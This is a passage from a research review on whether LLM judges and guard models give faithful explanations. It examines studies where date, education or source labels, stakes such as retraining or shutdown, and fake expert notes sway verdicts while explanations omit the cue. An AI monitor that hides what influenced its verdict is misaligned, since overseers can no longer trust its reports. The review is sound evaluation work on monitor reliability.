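The difference matters most when the shift is close to zero. If a judge follows the "female" label on 20 pairs and the "male" label on another 20, the shift is 0 although 40 verdicts have changed. Marioriyad and colleagues found gender shifts of between −6 and 4 points and concluded that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels, but these figures show only that the judges had no consistent preference for one gender. An advantage of the a − b version is that random changes mostly cancel out, since they should go both ways about equally often.

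### Results for dates

All six judges favoured the text with the newer date on both collections. The second measure in the table, the cue acknowledgment rate, is the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label.

| Judge model | ELI5: shift (points) | ELI5: acknowledgment | LitBench: shift (points) | LitBench: acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
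| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories depended mostly on the date label, yet none of its explanations mentioned a date. Gemma's and Qwen's explanations often mentioned dates for factual answers but almost never for stories, though their verdicts on stories shifted nearly as much. A judge's explanations may therefore mention a cue in one kind of task and omit it in another.

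GPT-4o's figures for dates are the same in both papers, so they probably come from the same runs and do not count as a replication. The earlier paper's other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shifted by 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on LitBench. Neither judge in that paper mentioned a label in any explanation.

### How to read the acknowledgment rate

The acknowledgment rate appears to cover every verdict, because the paper averages it over both labellings and does not restrict it to pairs where the verdict changed. The admission rate in the hint studies, which is easy to confuse with it, covers only the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option.

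Suppose a judge assesses 100 pairs twice, writing 200 explanations, and the label changes its verdict on 30 pairs. If both explanations for each of those 30 pairs acknowledge the label's effect, the acknowledgment rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. But when the two verdicts on a pair differ, one of them is the verdict the judge would have given without labels, so its explanation may not need to mention the label. If only the other explanation mentions it, the rate is 15%. A judge whose explanations are completely honest could therefore score anywhere from 15% to 30%, far below 100%.

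With this in mind, some of the results are clear and others are not:

- On LitBench, Claude 3 Haiku had a shift of 71 points for dates, so at least 142 of its 200 explanations belong to pairs where the verdict changed. None of them mentions a date.
- Qwen3-235B had a shift of 74 points for education on LitBench and an acknowledgment rate of 13%. About 26 explanations mention education, while at least 148 belong to pairs where the verdict changed. At most 18% of those 148 can have mentioned it.
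- On ELI5, Qwen3-235B had a shift of 32 points for dates and a rate of 57%, or 114 explanations. If the verdict changed on 32 pairs, 64 explanations belong to those pairs and 136 to the rest. Every one of the 64 might mention the date, or none might.

The most open-looking result is thus the least informative. To interpret it, one would need the rate for changed verdicts alone.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, do restrict the count in this way. They had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, which is close to a monitor's work, and write their reasoning before each decision. They made two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and looked for mentions of that feature only where the two decisions differed. They point out that the other pairs contain no evidence of influence and would only dilute the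 result.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 saw two versions of a loan application that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Of the responses where the decision changed, 12.4% cited religion.

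Even this rate is probably somewhat too low, because each version of an application got only one response and some decisions may have changed by chance. The study also found influences that the models cited, such as where a job applicant lived. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so omission is more common in some models than in others.

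### Mentioning a label without using it

The ethnicity labels produced the opposite mismatch. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 25%, but their verdicts shifted by only −3 and 0 points. These rates don't distinguish explanations that gave ethnicity as a reason, most of which were probably false, from those that mentioned it in order to dismiss it, which may have been accurate.

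*The Silent Judge* counts an explanation as acknowledging the label only if it mentions the label as a reason for the verdict, while the later paper counts any explicit reference to the label. Neither paper's method section specifies whether people or a program counted the mentions.

The earlier paper describes a faithful judge as one with a low shift rate and a high acknowledgment rate. This combination makes little sense, because a judge unaffected by the label has nothing to acknowledge and would be wrong to name the label as a reason. A better standard would be for the judge to name the label when it affects the verdict and not otherwise. To apply this standard, a tester has to look at the verdict and the explanation together for each pair.

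Counting how often explanations mention a label also misses explanations that change to suit the label without naming it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) examines such explanations from models that judge summaries.

### Source, education and age

GPT-4o consistently preferred text labelled as written by an expert to text labelled as written by a human, a human to a language model, and a language model to an unknown source. On ELI5, the largest shift its source labels caused was 18 points, between an expert and an unknown author, and none of its explanations mentioned either label. The effects were often larger on LitBench, where Gemma 3 27B favoured stories with a human label over those with a language-model label by 45 points and mentioned the source in 1.5% of its explanations.

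Education had some of the strongest effects. On LitBench, Claude 3 Haiku favoured supposedly educated authors by 65 points and Llama 3 70B by 46, but they acknowledged education in only 1.5% and 5.5% of their explanations. On ELI5, Qwen mentioned education in 76% of explanations and Gemma in 58%, while the other four judges did so in 7% or fewer. Judges also tended to favour older authors. On LitBench, this preference reached 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and none of the six judges ever mentioned age.

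Across all labels and judges, verdicts shifted by an average of about 23 points on LitBench and 18 on ELI5, ignoring direction. Judges acknowledged the labels less often on LitBench (2%) than on ELI5 (10%). Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. Judges may also mention a label more often when it sounds like an acceptable reason. A label about date or education can bear on whether a factual answer is right, but it is an odd reason to prefer a story. Qwen often mentioned ethnicity, which does not fit this idea unless most of those mentions dismissed the label.

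### Limits of the label experiments

The ELI5 prompt told judges to consider "correctness and clarity" and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better. It did not ask what had influenced the verdict. A judge following these instructions would discuss the text, and one sentence leaves little room for anything else. The near-zero rates are therefore good evidence about the short reasons judges normally attach to verdicts, but weaker evidence about how a judge would answer a moderator who asked directly whether the date had mattered.

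Some of the labels are also partly relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown author, so a sensible person who couldn't check the answers might use such labels too. This justifies part of the shift on ELI5 but hardly any of the shift on LitBench. Even when a label is a legitimate reason for a verdict, the explanation should mention it.

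With 100 pairs per collection, the small shifts are uncertain. A shift of 6 points means the judge followed one label on six more pairs than it followed the other. The shifts of 30 points or more are too large to be sampling error, and finding no mentions in 200 explanations leaves little doubt that mentions were rare. The main limit on those results is that the judges are old, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger models.

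### Judges told what their verdicts would lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judge models what would happen to the model that wrote the text, rather than attaching a label to the text itself. They collected 1,520 responses, from harmless answers and refusals to openly dangerous instructions, and asked three judge models to classify each one as safe or unsafe. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. In the other prompts, they told the judges that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

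Gupta and colleagues report that all three judges became more lenient. The largest change was in how DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, judged subtly harmful responses, such as a text on household chemicals that describes dangerous reactions without a warning. It labelled 33.1% of these responses unsafe at baseline and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected this prompt to make judges stricter.

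DeepSeek-R1-32B was also the only judge whose chain of thought they could search. They searched it for terms about retraining, shutdown, deployment, stakes and strategy, and found none in the 4,560 judgments made under the three prompts that mentioned consequences. They conclude that the judges act on the consequences without reasoning about them, and that reading the chain of thought therefore cannot reveal the bias.

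The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The full results cover two safety collections, HarmBench and WildGuard, and the drop from 33.1% to 23.3% comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the same judge with the same deployment prompt became slightly stricter on all four types of response. In the published figures for both collections, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, prompt and type of response, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Gupta and colleagues count the unchanged ones as lenient. They report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each judge and prompt, but averaging the figures in their full tables gives drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

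Chance may explain part of what remains. DeepSeek-R1-32B ran with a setting that makes its output vary, and the study compared all three prompts with a single baseline run, so an unusually strict baseline would make every prompt look lenient. The study also had no control prompt that added a neutral sentence of similar length. Other changes of context can also make judges more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judges are more lenient about a rule when it appears within a full set of rules than when it appears alone, with significant changes for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model.

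The absence of matches is surprising. The search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which would normally appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content, whether or not the judge was thinking about retraining. The full tables also account for only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. Perhaps the search did not cover all of the reasoning. The result fits the pattern in the label experiments, but alone it is not strong evidence that a reasoning judge hides what influenced it.

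### Tests on newer judges

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) ran similar tests on five recent judges and two older ones. To measure a cue's effect, it sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the cue. For example, Qwen3.8-27B changed 10% of its verdicts when the prompt named the models behind the answers, but it also changed 9% when the original prompt was repeated, so the names account for only about 1 percentage point.

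The correction slightly underestimates the cue's effect, because a chance change can undo a change that the cue caused. If a cue changes 20 verdicts in 100 and chance changes 10, then on average two of the chance changes will reverse the cue's changes and eight will fall on the other 80 verdicts. That makes 26 changed verdicts, and subtracting 10 gives 16 instead of 20.

The table shows the corrected number of changed verdicts per 100.

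| Cue | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the models that supposedly wrote the answers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A group identity, such as "female" or "refugee" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A neutral note ("software engineer") | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| A claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
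| An invented citation on the better answer | 14 | 29 | 35 | 29 | 31 | 26 |
| An emotional tone | 30 | 38 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 35 |

Labels about the author now have little effect. The identity notes changed about as many verdicts as the neutral note, and the names of famous models changed few. The prompt probably helped, since it told judges to ignore the assistants' names and the prompt in the earlier label experiments did not. The cues did not include dates or education, which had strongly affected the older judges' verdicts.

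Citations and tone still change many verdicts, but these changes are less clearly mistakes. One invented citation has Nelson Mandela commenting in 1994 on a bird leaving its nest, and a judge may be right to distrust an answer that includes it. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Because these cues are part of the answer, an explanation that criticises a dubious source or an overwrought style could be faithful.

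Lukassen and colleagues did not score the explanations, but they print one that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote before giving its verdict. In it, the model mentioned the claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer and wrote that this "doesn't change my assessment". The model then chose the better answer. But claims of this kind changed about 6 in 100 of its verdicts, so a similar sentence in another explanation could be false.

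Some newer judges can also use tools to check the work they assess. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on records of AI agents doing tasks such as fixing software or moving a database. They added a false note to the prompt, which said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found that it did or did not meet the requirements. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it. Each judge assessed each item three times with the note and three times without it, and the majority verdict in each condition counted. Depending on the judge and the type of task, the note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts.

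In one case, the judge queried a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the work in deference to the expert. In this type of error, the judge investigates, states the right conclusion and then overrides it. A second model compared the runs with and without the note and classified most of the two Claude judges' harmful changes as this type, 67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7. In the remaining cases, the judge made up support for the note or stopped checking too early.

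Here a reader of the judge's record could often see what had gone wrong, which was almost never possible with the short reasons in the label experiments. The cue also differed, because the expert's note stated a verdict and a date or source label does not. A judge that finds evidence against a stated verdict has to deal with the conflict somewhere in its text. When Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 to identify the errors in failed runs, a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as meaningless text of the same length.

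## The same verdict with different reasons: judging summaries under true, false and empty labels

A judge model's explanation can change to suit a label without mentioning the label. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026), Kumar, Tapwal and Maple tested for this by comparing the explanations that judges gave for the same summaries under different labels. They also tested whether labels influence judges less when the judges must write down their evidence before choosing.

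Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters served as judges. Each read a document and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary or declared a tie. The source labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program, which builds a summary by copying sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** the correct labels.
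- **Flipped:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** official-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Corrected:** flipped labels first, then the true ones once the judge has answered.

The judges chose real language-model summaries over the traditional kind at least 970 times in 1,000. To separate the effect of labels from that of quality, Kumar and colleagues ran most of their tests on pairs of paraphrases by the same language model. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Since a language model wrote both summaries, the "true" labels are false for one summary in every pair.

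Each judge worked with three prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and then two to four sentences of explanation. The rubric prompt added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence-lock prompt, called Proof-Before-Preference, told the judge to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before giving any verdict. The judge then had to treat the notes as fixed, score both summaries from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and add up the scores.

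### Cue invariance

Let X be the document and its two summaries, C the labels, r the verdict and e the explanation. Let φ be any measurable property of an explanation, such as how often it praises detail. A judge is cue-invariant if

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X].

If both equations hold, changing the labels on the same texts changes neither the probability of each verdict nor the average properties of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues call it outcome anchoring when the first equation fails and rationale anchoring when the second fails.

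They define faithfulness as Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X), meaning that learning the explanation should not change how likely each verdict is, and they use cue invariance as a substitute for it. That definition doesn't work. Suppose a judge picks summary A in six runs out of ten and accurately explains its choice each time. An explanation that praises A raises the probability of A from 0.6 to nearly 1, so the judge counts as unfaithful even though its explanations are accurate.

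Cue invariance is easier to test, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that always picks the first summary and always writes "it is clearer" satisfies both equations. The second equation also penalises a judge for truthfully mentioning a label that its verdict depends on.

### Anchoring, or a preference for the first summary

Kumar and colleagues measure outcome anchoring by comparing each labelled condition with the blind one. The anchoring score is f / (f + o + t), where f is the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary labelled as a language model's, o is the rise for the other summary, and t is the rise in ties. Any fall counts as zero.

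With the direct prompt and no labels, Gemma-2-9B picked the first summary 540 times out of 1,000. The true labels attribute that summary to a language model, and they raised the count to 1,000. So f is 0.46, o and t are 0, and the score is 1. The flipped labels favour the second summary, but Gemma still picked the first more often than it did without labels, 800 times. Now f is 0, o is 0.26 and the score is 0.

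With the direct prompt, all five judges scored 1 under true labels and about 0 under flipped ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the judges were highly sensitive to labels but moved little towards the wrong answer when the labels were false. But a judge comparing two paraphrases by the same model cannot tell which labels are false, so if it followed labels, it would score close to 1 in both conditions. The raw counts suggest another explanation.

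| Judge, direct prompt | First summary chosen: blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding source labels moved every judge towards the first summary, whichever label it had. Mistral and Zephyr picked the first summary every time under both labellings, so swapping the labels changed none of their verdicts. The difference between the two labellings, which is also how the experiments with dates and education measured the shift, is 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and 0 for the other three. With the rubric prompt, the difference is below 3 points for all five judges.

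Kumar and colleagues say they randomised the order of the summaries. If "first" in these counts means a particular summary rather than a position, the pattern is even harder to explain, because the two paraphrases were interchangeable. In either case, the presence of labels mattered much more than their content.

Small judges can lean heavily on position when they have to answer at once. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 comparisons in which a small judge would not have opened its reply with a verdict. When they forced a verdict from the first token, swapping the order of the answers reversed the choice in 89.7% of cases, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write first. The direct prompt also asks for the verdict first, but that can't fully explain the effect, because the same judges split roughly evenly without labels, and Qwen moved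 strongly towards the second summary under placebo labels. The effect may also be limited to small models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five larger judges pairs of identical answers and found a net preference for the first of at most 4 points.

The anchoring score also ignores the size of a shift, so Qwen with the evidence lock scores 0.77 under true labels because of 13 verdicts in 1,000. Some published scores don't match the counts. Qwen with the rubric prompt has a published score near 1 under flipped labels, but the formula gives 0, because Qwen picked the second summary 104 times without labels and only 42 times with them.

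### Revisions after a correction

The corrected condition produced the largest difference between the prompts. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict after learning that the first labels were wrong.

| Judge | Direct | Rubric | Evidence lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
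| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Kumar and colleagues' counts for two judges conflict with their view that the high rates are evidence that the verdicts depended on the labels. With the direct prompt and flipped labels, Mistral picked the first summary in all 1,000 cases, so the 76% of verdicts that changed must have moved away from it. But when Mistral saw the corrected labels from the start, which attributed that summary to a language model, it also picked the first summary every time. The same is true of Zephyr. If these figures come from the same pairs, the judges were probably reacting to being told that something was wrong and asked again. None of the five conditions tests this by repeating the question without changing the labels.

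The low rates for the evidence lock are mostly due to ties. With this prompt, judges declared a tie in 82% to 92% of cases under flipped labels, while the direct prompt produced no ties. A tie is the right answer for two equally good paraphrases, so the evidence lock improved the verdicts here. But a judge that always answered "tie" would look perfectly robust, and Kumar and colleagues do not show whether the evidence lock still finds the better summary when there is one.

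### How far the explanations drifted

The claim that judges give different reasons for the same verdict depends on a measure called explanation drift. Kumar and colleagues take the cases where a judge reached the same verdict with and without labels, convert both explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compute

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

Cosine similarity is 1 for texts with the same representation, close to 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. Drift therefore runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated texts should score about 0.5.

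The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 corresponds to similarities of −0.50 (1 − 2 × 0.75) to −0.62. Two explanations of why the same summary of the same document is better should share much of their vocabulary and subject, so their similarity should be well above zero. Even two unrelated texts would normally have a similarity near zero. The figures are therefore very unlikely to be correct as defined. If Kumar and colleagues forgot to divide by 2, the similarities would be 0.19 to 0.25, which is possible but still low.

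In the same study's tests with padded or more confident summaries, drift was only 0.08 to 0.28, which corresponds to similarities of 0.84 to 0.44. These values are believable and suggest that explanations change somewhat when the verdict stays the same. But the summaries themselves had changed in those tests, so a good explanation might need to change too.

Even a correct figure for the drift that the labels cause would mean little without a control, such as the drift from a neutral note of the same length.

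A second measure scores an explanation 1 if it is closer in meaning to a description of the label that the condition favours, 0 if it is closer to a description of the opposite label, and 0.5 if it is closer to neither. Mistral scored about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35 and the other three 0.10 or less. Kumar and colleagues describe Mistral and Llama as the most label-aligned, but by the formula every judge's explanations were closer to the opposite label more often than not. Without scores for the blind explanations, we can't tell whether the labels had any effect.

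Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals and no variation across repeated runs, so their published numbers are weak evidence that labels make judges rewrite their reasons. Their definition of cue invariance and set of conditions are still useful, and other researchers could rerun the test with fairly few resources.

### Padded summaries and rubrics

Kumar and colleagues also padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary with the direct prompt, depending on the judge, 9% to 14% with the rubric prompt, and at most 2% with the evidence lock. Explanations also fitted the padding more often with the rubric prompt (48% to 70%) than with the direct prompt (30% to 55%), for instance by treating length as detail. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects.

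A rubric can plausibly make things worse, because a judge told to assess completeness can reward length under that criterion, and its explanation will then sound more principled than "it was longer". But the experiment may not have tested reasoning with a rubric. Kumar and colleagues describe the rubric prompt as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, while the template they print asks for a verdict followed by an explanation. A judge using that template would have given its verdict before writing any reasoning.

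Other studies suggest that reasoning before the verdict helps. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) padded the worse of two answers and measured how consistent a small judge, Qwen3-4B, remained. Its consistency was 73.9% when it answered at once and 83.5% when it reasoned freely first. On most of their tasks, the judge was less accurate with a rubric and no reasoning than with free reasoning. On safety questions, however, the rubric alone was the most accurate, at 95%, compared with 88% for free reasoning and 84% for neither. They attribute this to safety judgments applying a specific policy.

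The effect of padding also varies between models. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer of two equivalent answers by a net 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter by 12. The tests used only 50 such pairs, but differences this large make it risky to generalise from five small judges.

### Verdicts computed from written claims

The evidence lock is meant to make the judge derive its verdict from its explanation. If the verdict is a fixed function of the notes, a cue can change the verdict only by changing the notes. The printed prompt includes instructions to work this way but doesn't enforce them. The labels and summaries appear in the same prompt as the scoring instructions, and the judge adds up the scores itself, so it could choose a winner first and then score to match.

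Judges' overall verdicts often depart from their own scores on individual criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare chatbot answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. They fitted the verdicts to a weighted sum of the five scores and to a more flexible formula with squares and products, then measured how much of the variation in verdicts neither could explain. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning and about 90% for the same model without it. Some of this may be legitimate, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, while the fitted weights were the same throughout.

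The scores on different criteria were also strongly correlated, above 0.93 for most pairs, as though one overall impression had shaped them all. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looks for this "halo" effect in essay scoring. In one comparison, LLM judges showed at least as much of it as trained human raters, but a check with matched scoring schemes found no credible excess in the judges.

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, leaves the arithmetic to a separate program. MARS sorts software files into harmless and malicious ones. A language model reads evidence extracted from a file and writes a list of claims, assigning each a category and a severity from 1 to 5. The program then computes

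score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity factor),

where the severity factor rises from 0.55 to 1.5. A score below one threshold gives "benign", and a score at least twice that threshold gives "malicious". Anything between is "suspicious". For the model GLM-5.2 the thresholds are 3.025 and 6.05. An invented file shows how this works.

| Claim about the file | Weight | Severity factor | Contribution |
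|---|---|---|---|
| It may start itself whenever the computer starts | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| It contains web addresses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It has a trusted publisher's signature | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

The verdict is "benign". An analyst who suspects that the signature is stolen can delete that claim, which raises the score to 3.5 and changes the verdict to "suspicious". The program uses only the claims, so the result is certain and she doesn't need to run the model again. No post-hoc explanation offers a comparable guarantee. Choi recomputed 9,456 stored verdicts from their claims and got the same label every time, even for two models that their provider had since withdrawn.

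The guarantee covers the calculation, which includes the weights and thresholds as well as the claims. When Choi applied the deployed version's scoring rules to the same records, only 49.5% of the labels stayed the same. The claims without the formula are therefore an incomplete explanation.

Traceability also reduced accuracy. When Choi asked six models for a verdict directly from the same evidence, they were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate than the claims and formula. The models probably used information that the claims left out or the weights undervalued. Alerts were also more consistent across repeated runs when the models gave verdicts directly. Although the formula always treats the same claims alike, the model sometimes writes different claims from one run to the next.

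This loss may be avoidable. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built SafetyAnalyst, a guard model that works on a similar principle. It lists the people an answer could affect, the harms and benefits to each, and how likely and serious these are. A formula with 28 weights turns the list into a score. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2 across six sets of prompts. The best of the other dedicated guard models reached 71.7, and GPT-4 reached 81.6. Li and colleagues fitted their weights to 500 labelled prompts, whereas Choi set the category weights by hand, which may explain some of the difference. However, SafetyAnalyst takes about 6 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.2 for its closest competitor.

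### What a traceable score leaves open

Li and colleagues asked 126 people to rate the listed harms and benefits, and most found them plausible. Their ratings do not show why the model listed them. Choi states that the link between claims and score does not show that the claims are correct or reveal the model's internal reasoning.

Researchers found this problem earlier in systems where one network, the selector, picks words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that first classifies a review itself, then passes on the first word if the review is positive and the first two words if it isn't. The classifier only has to count the words, so they fully determine the verdict without explaining why the review was judged positive or negative.

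Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this a Trojan explanation in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They looked for signs of it in real systems by training another network to predict a system's verdicts from the positions of the selected words alone. For film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. So the positions carried information about the verdict, but this doesn't show that the classifier used it.

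A selector can also pass the classifier a word that looks like a plausible reason but did not determine the selector's decision. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. The selector labels the review negative because of the word "Iran", but passes on "disappointed". The classifier then also labels the review negative, and "disappointed" looks like a sensible reason to a reader.

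A model could make the same substitution through the severity ratings in MARS. Raising a claim's severity from 2 to 5 doubles its contribution to the score. A model that recognised a malicious program by a name in the file could rate ordinary network functions as severe, and the score would then trace back to those functions rather than to the name. Choi notes that product names and publishers remained visible in the evidence and may have helped models recognise files.

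*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for this kind of hidden information in models that predict named concepts and then derive a label from them. The test checks whether the predicted concepts reveal more about the label than the correct concept values would. Applying it to MARS would require experts to write correct claims and severities for a sample of files, which Choi's study did not include.

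Suppose the pet owners' forum adopted a guard model that writes claims for a formula to score. With the account line in the prompt, the model might rate the request for poison at severity 4 instead of 2. The record would trace the verdict to the request and omit the account. The forum could prevent this by removing the line from the prompt before the model writes its claims, but not by locking the claims, because the line would already have affected them.

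Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order. The model first predicts from the full text, a selector then picks out evidence for that prediction, and a last step verifies the selection. The evidence only supports the verdict, without implying that the model used it to decide. A malware scanner built this way could keep the more accurate direct verdict and run the claims through the formula as a check. If the formula gave a different label, the analyst would know that the recorded claims do not account for the verdict.

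## Guard models that decide first and explain on request

Guard models have to respond quickly, and writing an explanation takes much longer than returning a label. Some developers therefore have the model return its verdict at once and write an explanation only if someone asks for one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a family of open guard models from Alibaba that works this way.

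### A verdict in one token

The prompt for YuFeng-XGuard lists 28 risk categories, such as "Drug Crimes" and "Personal Privacy", along with "Safe". Each has a short code, and the model's first token is one of these codes. The probability of that token serves as the confidence score. The system blocks a text if the confidence in a risk category reaches a threshold, which operators can set separately for each category. Lin and colleagues used 0.5 for users' prompts and 0.8 for chatbots' replies. An operator who needs only the verdict can stop the model after the first token. Otherwise the model goes on to write, in the prompt's words, "a concise justification".

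The explanation therefore supports the code, even if the system's action doesn't match it. Suppose the most likely code for a chatbot's reply is "Drug Crimes", with a probability of 0.6, but the threshold is 0.8, so the system lets the reply through. An auditor who asks for an explanation will still get an argument that the reply concerns drug crime.

The explanation may also hide how close the decision was. In one published example, a text expresses sympathy for an armed group, and the operator's rule bans only explicit praise of terrorist leaders. The model returned "Safe" with a confidence of 0.45, so the risk categories together had a higher probability than "Safe". Its explanation mentions that the text may imply sympathy, but states firmly that the text does not meet the criteria.

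In another example, the explanation contains a counting error. The operator's rule bans intimate descriptions that use more than three adjectives for a body part such as the collarbone. The text uses three adjectives for a woman's fingers and two for the curve of her collarbone. The model flagged it with a confidence of 0.90 and explained that the text describes the collarbone with four adjectives, but then listed five, three of which describe the fingers. The verdict may still be what the operator wanted, but it can't have come from a correct count.

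The operator could check whether the number of adjectives mattered by deleting some and reading the probability again. This is easier than testing a monitor that returns only a label, because a single run gives the probability. Suppose the pet owners' forum uses such a guard model with a threshold of 0.5. For the post about poisoning a dog, the leading risk category has a probability of 0.62 with the account line and 0.41 without it. Two runs are enough to show that removing the line changes the verdict, though the moderator should still try a few trivial edits for comparison.

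### Where the explanations come from

Lin and colleagues trained the main model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 2.8 million examples. Each contains a text, a category code and an explanation. A larger model, the annotator, wrote the code and the explanation, and a second large model checked them for accuracy and coherence. Large models then corrected logical inconsistencies in the explanations.

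Training maximises

log p(y | x) + log p(e | x, y),

where x is the text with its instructions, y is the code in the training example and e is the explanation. Lin and colleagues argue that this implicitly guides the model towards verdicts that it can coherently justify. The formula gives little support for this. In the second term, y is the code from the training data, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the model learns to write an explanation for whatever code comes before it. At best, the explanations it learns from describe the annotator's reasons.

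The team did notice a related problem in its data. To teach the guard model to follow custom rules, they had another model invent rules that would either keep or reverse the verdict on a text. When that model wrote the rule and the verdict in one pass, it could make up a justification for a badly written rule, so they ran it again with the text and the rule but not the intended verdict. This probably removed some rationalisation from the training data, but the guard model still learned from another model's reasons.

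### What the evaluations measured

The benchmarks for YuFeng-XGuard tested its verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter model had the best average F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of the models compared, at 82.8% on prompts and 85.7% on replies. Lin and colleagues write that the explanations "expose the underlying reasoning process", but they report no test of whether an explanation matches what caused the first token.

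One experiment by Lin and colleagues offers indirect evidence on whether the model's explanations reflect how it reaches its verdicts. They trained versions of the model on 2 million examples and compared giving the verdict first with explaining first. After ordinary training, explaining first lowered the F1 score in all eight groups of tests, by an average of 1.4 points. They suggest that the written reasoning may distract the model from an accurate judgment. If the explanations stated the model's usual grounds for its verdicts, we would not expect giving them first to lower the score. However, the model had been trained to give the verdict first, so the unfamiliar order may explain some of the loss. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels reversed the result in six of the eight groups, but the released model was not trained this way.

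In *TRACE*, an outside team (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models, including YuFeng-XGuard, on prompts, replies and the reasoning that chatbots write before replying. They scored each model's verdicts and the passages it gave as evidence. Their reference passages came mostly from three large language models. The larger YuFeng-XGuard scored between 84% and 88% for its verdicts, but only 12% to 15% for its evidence's overlap with the reference passages. No other guard model did better on evidence.

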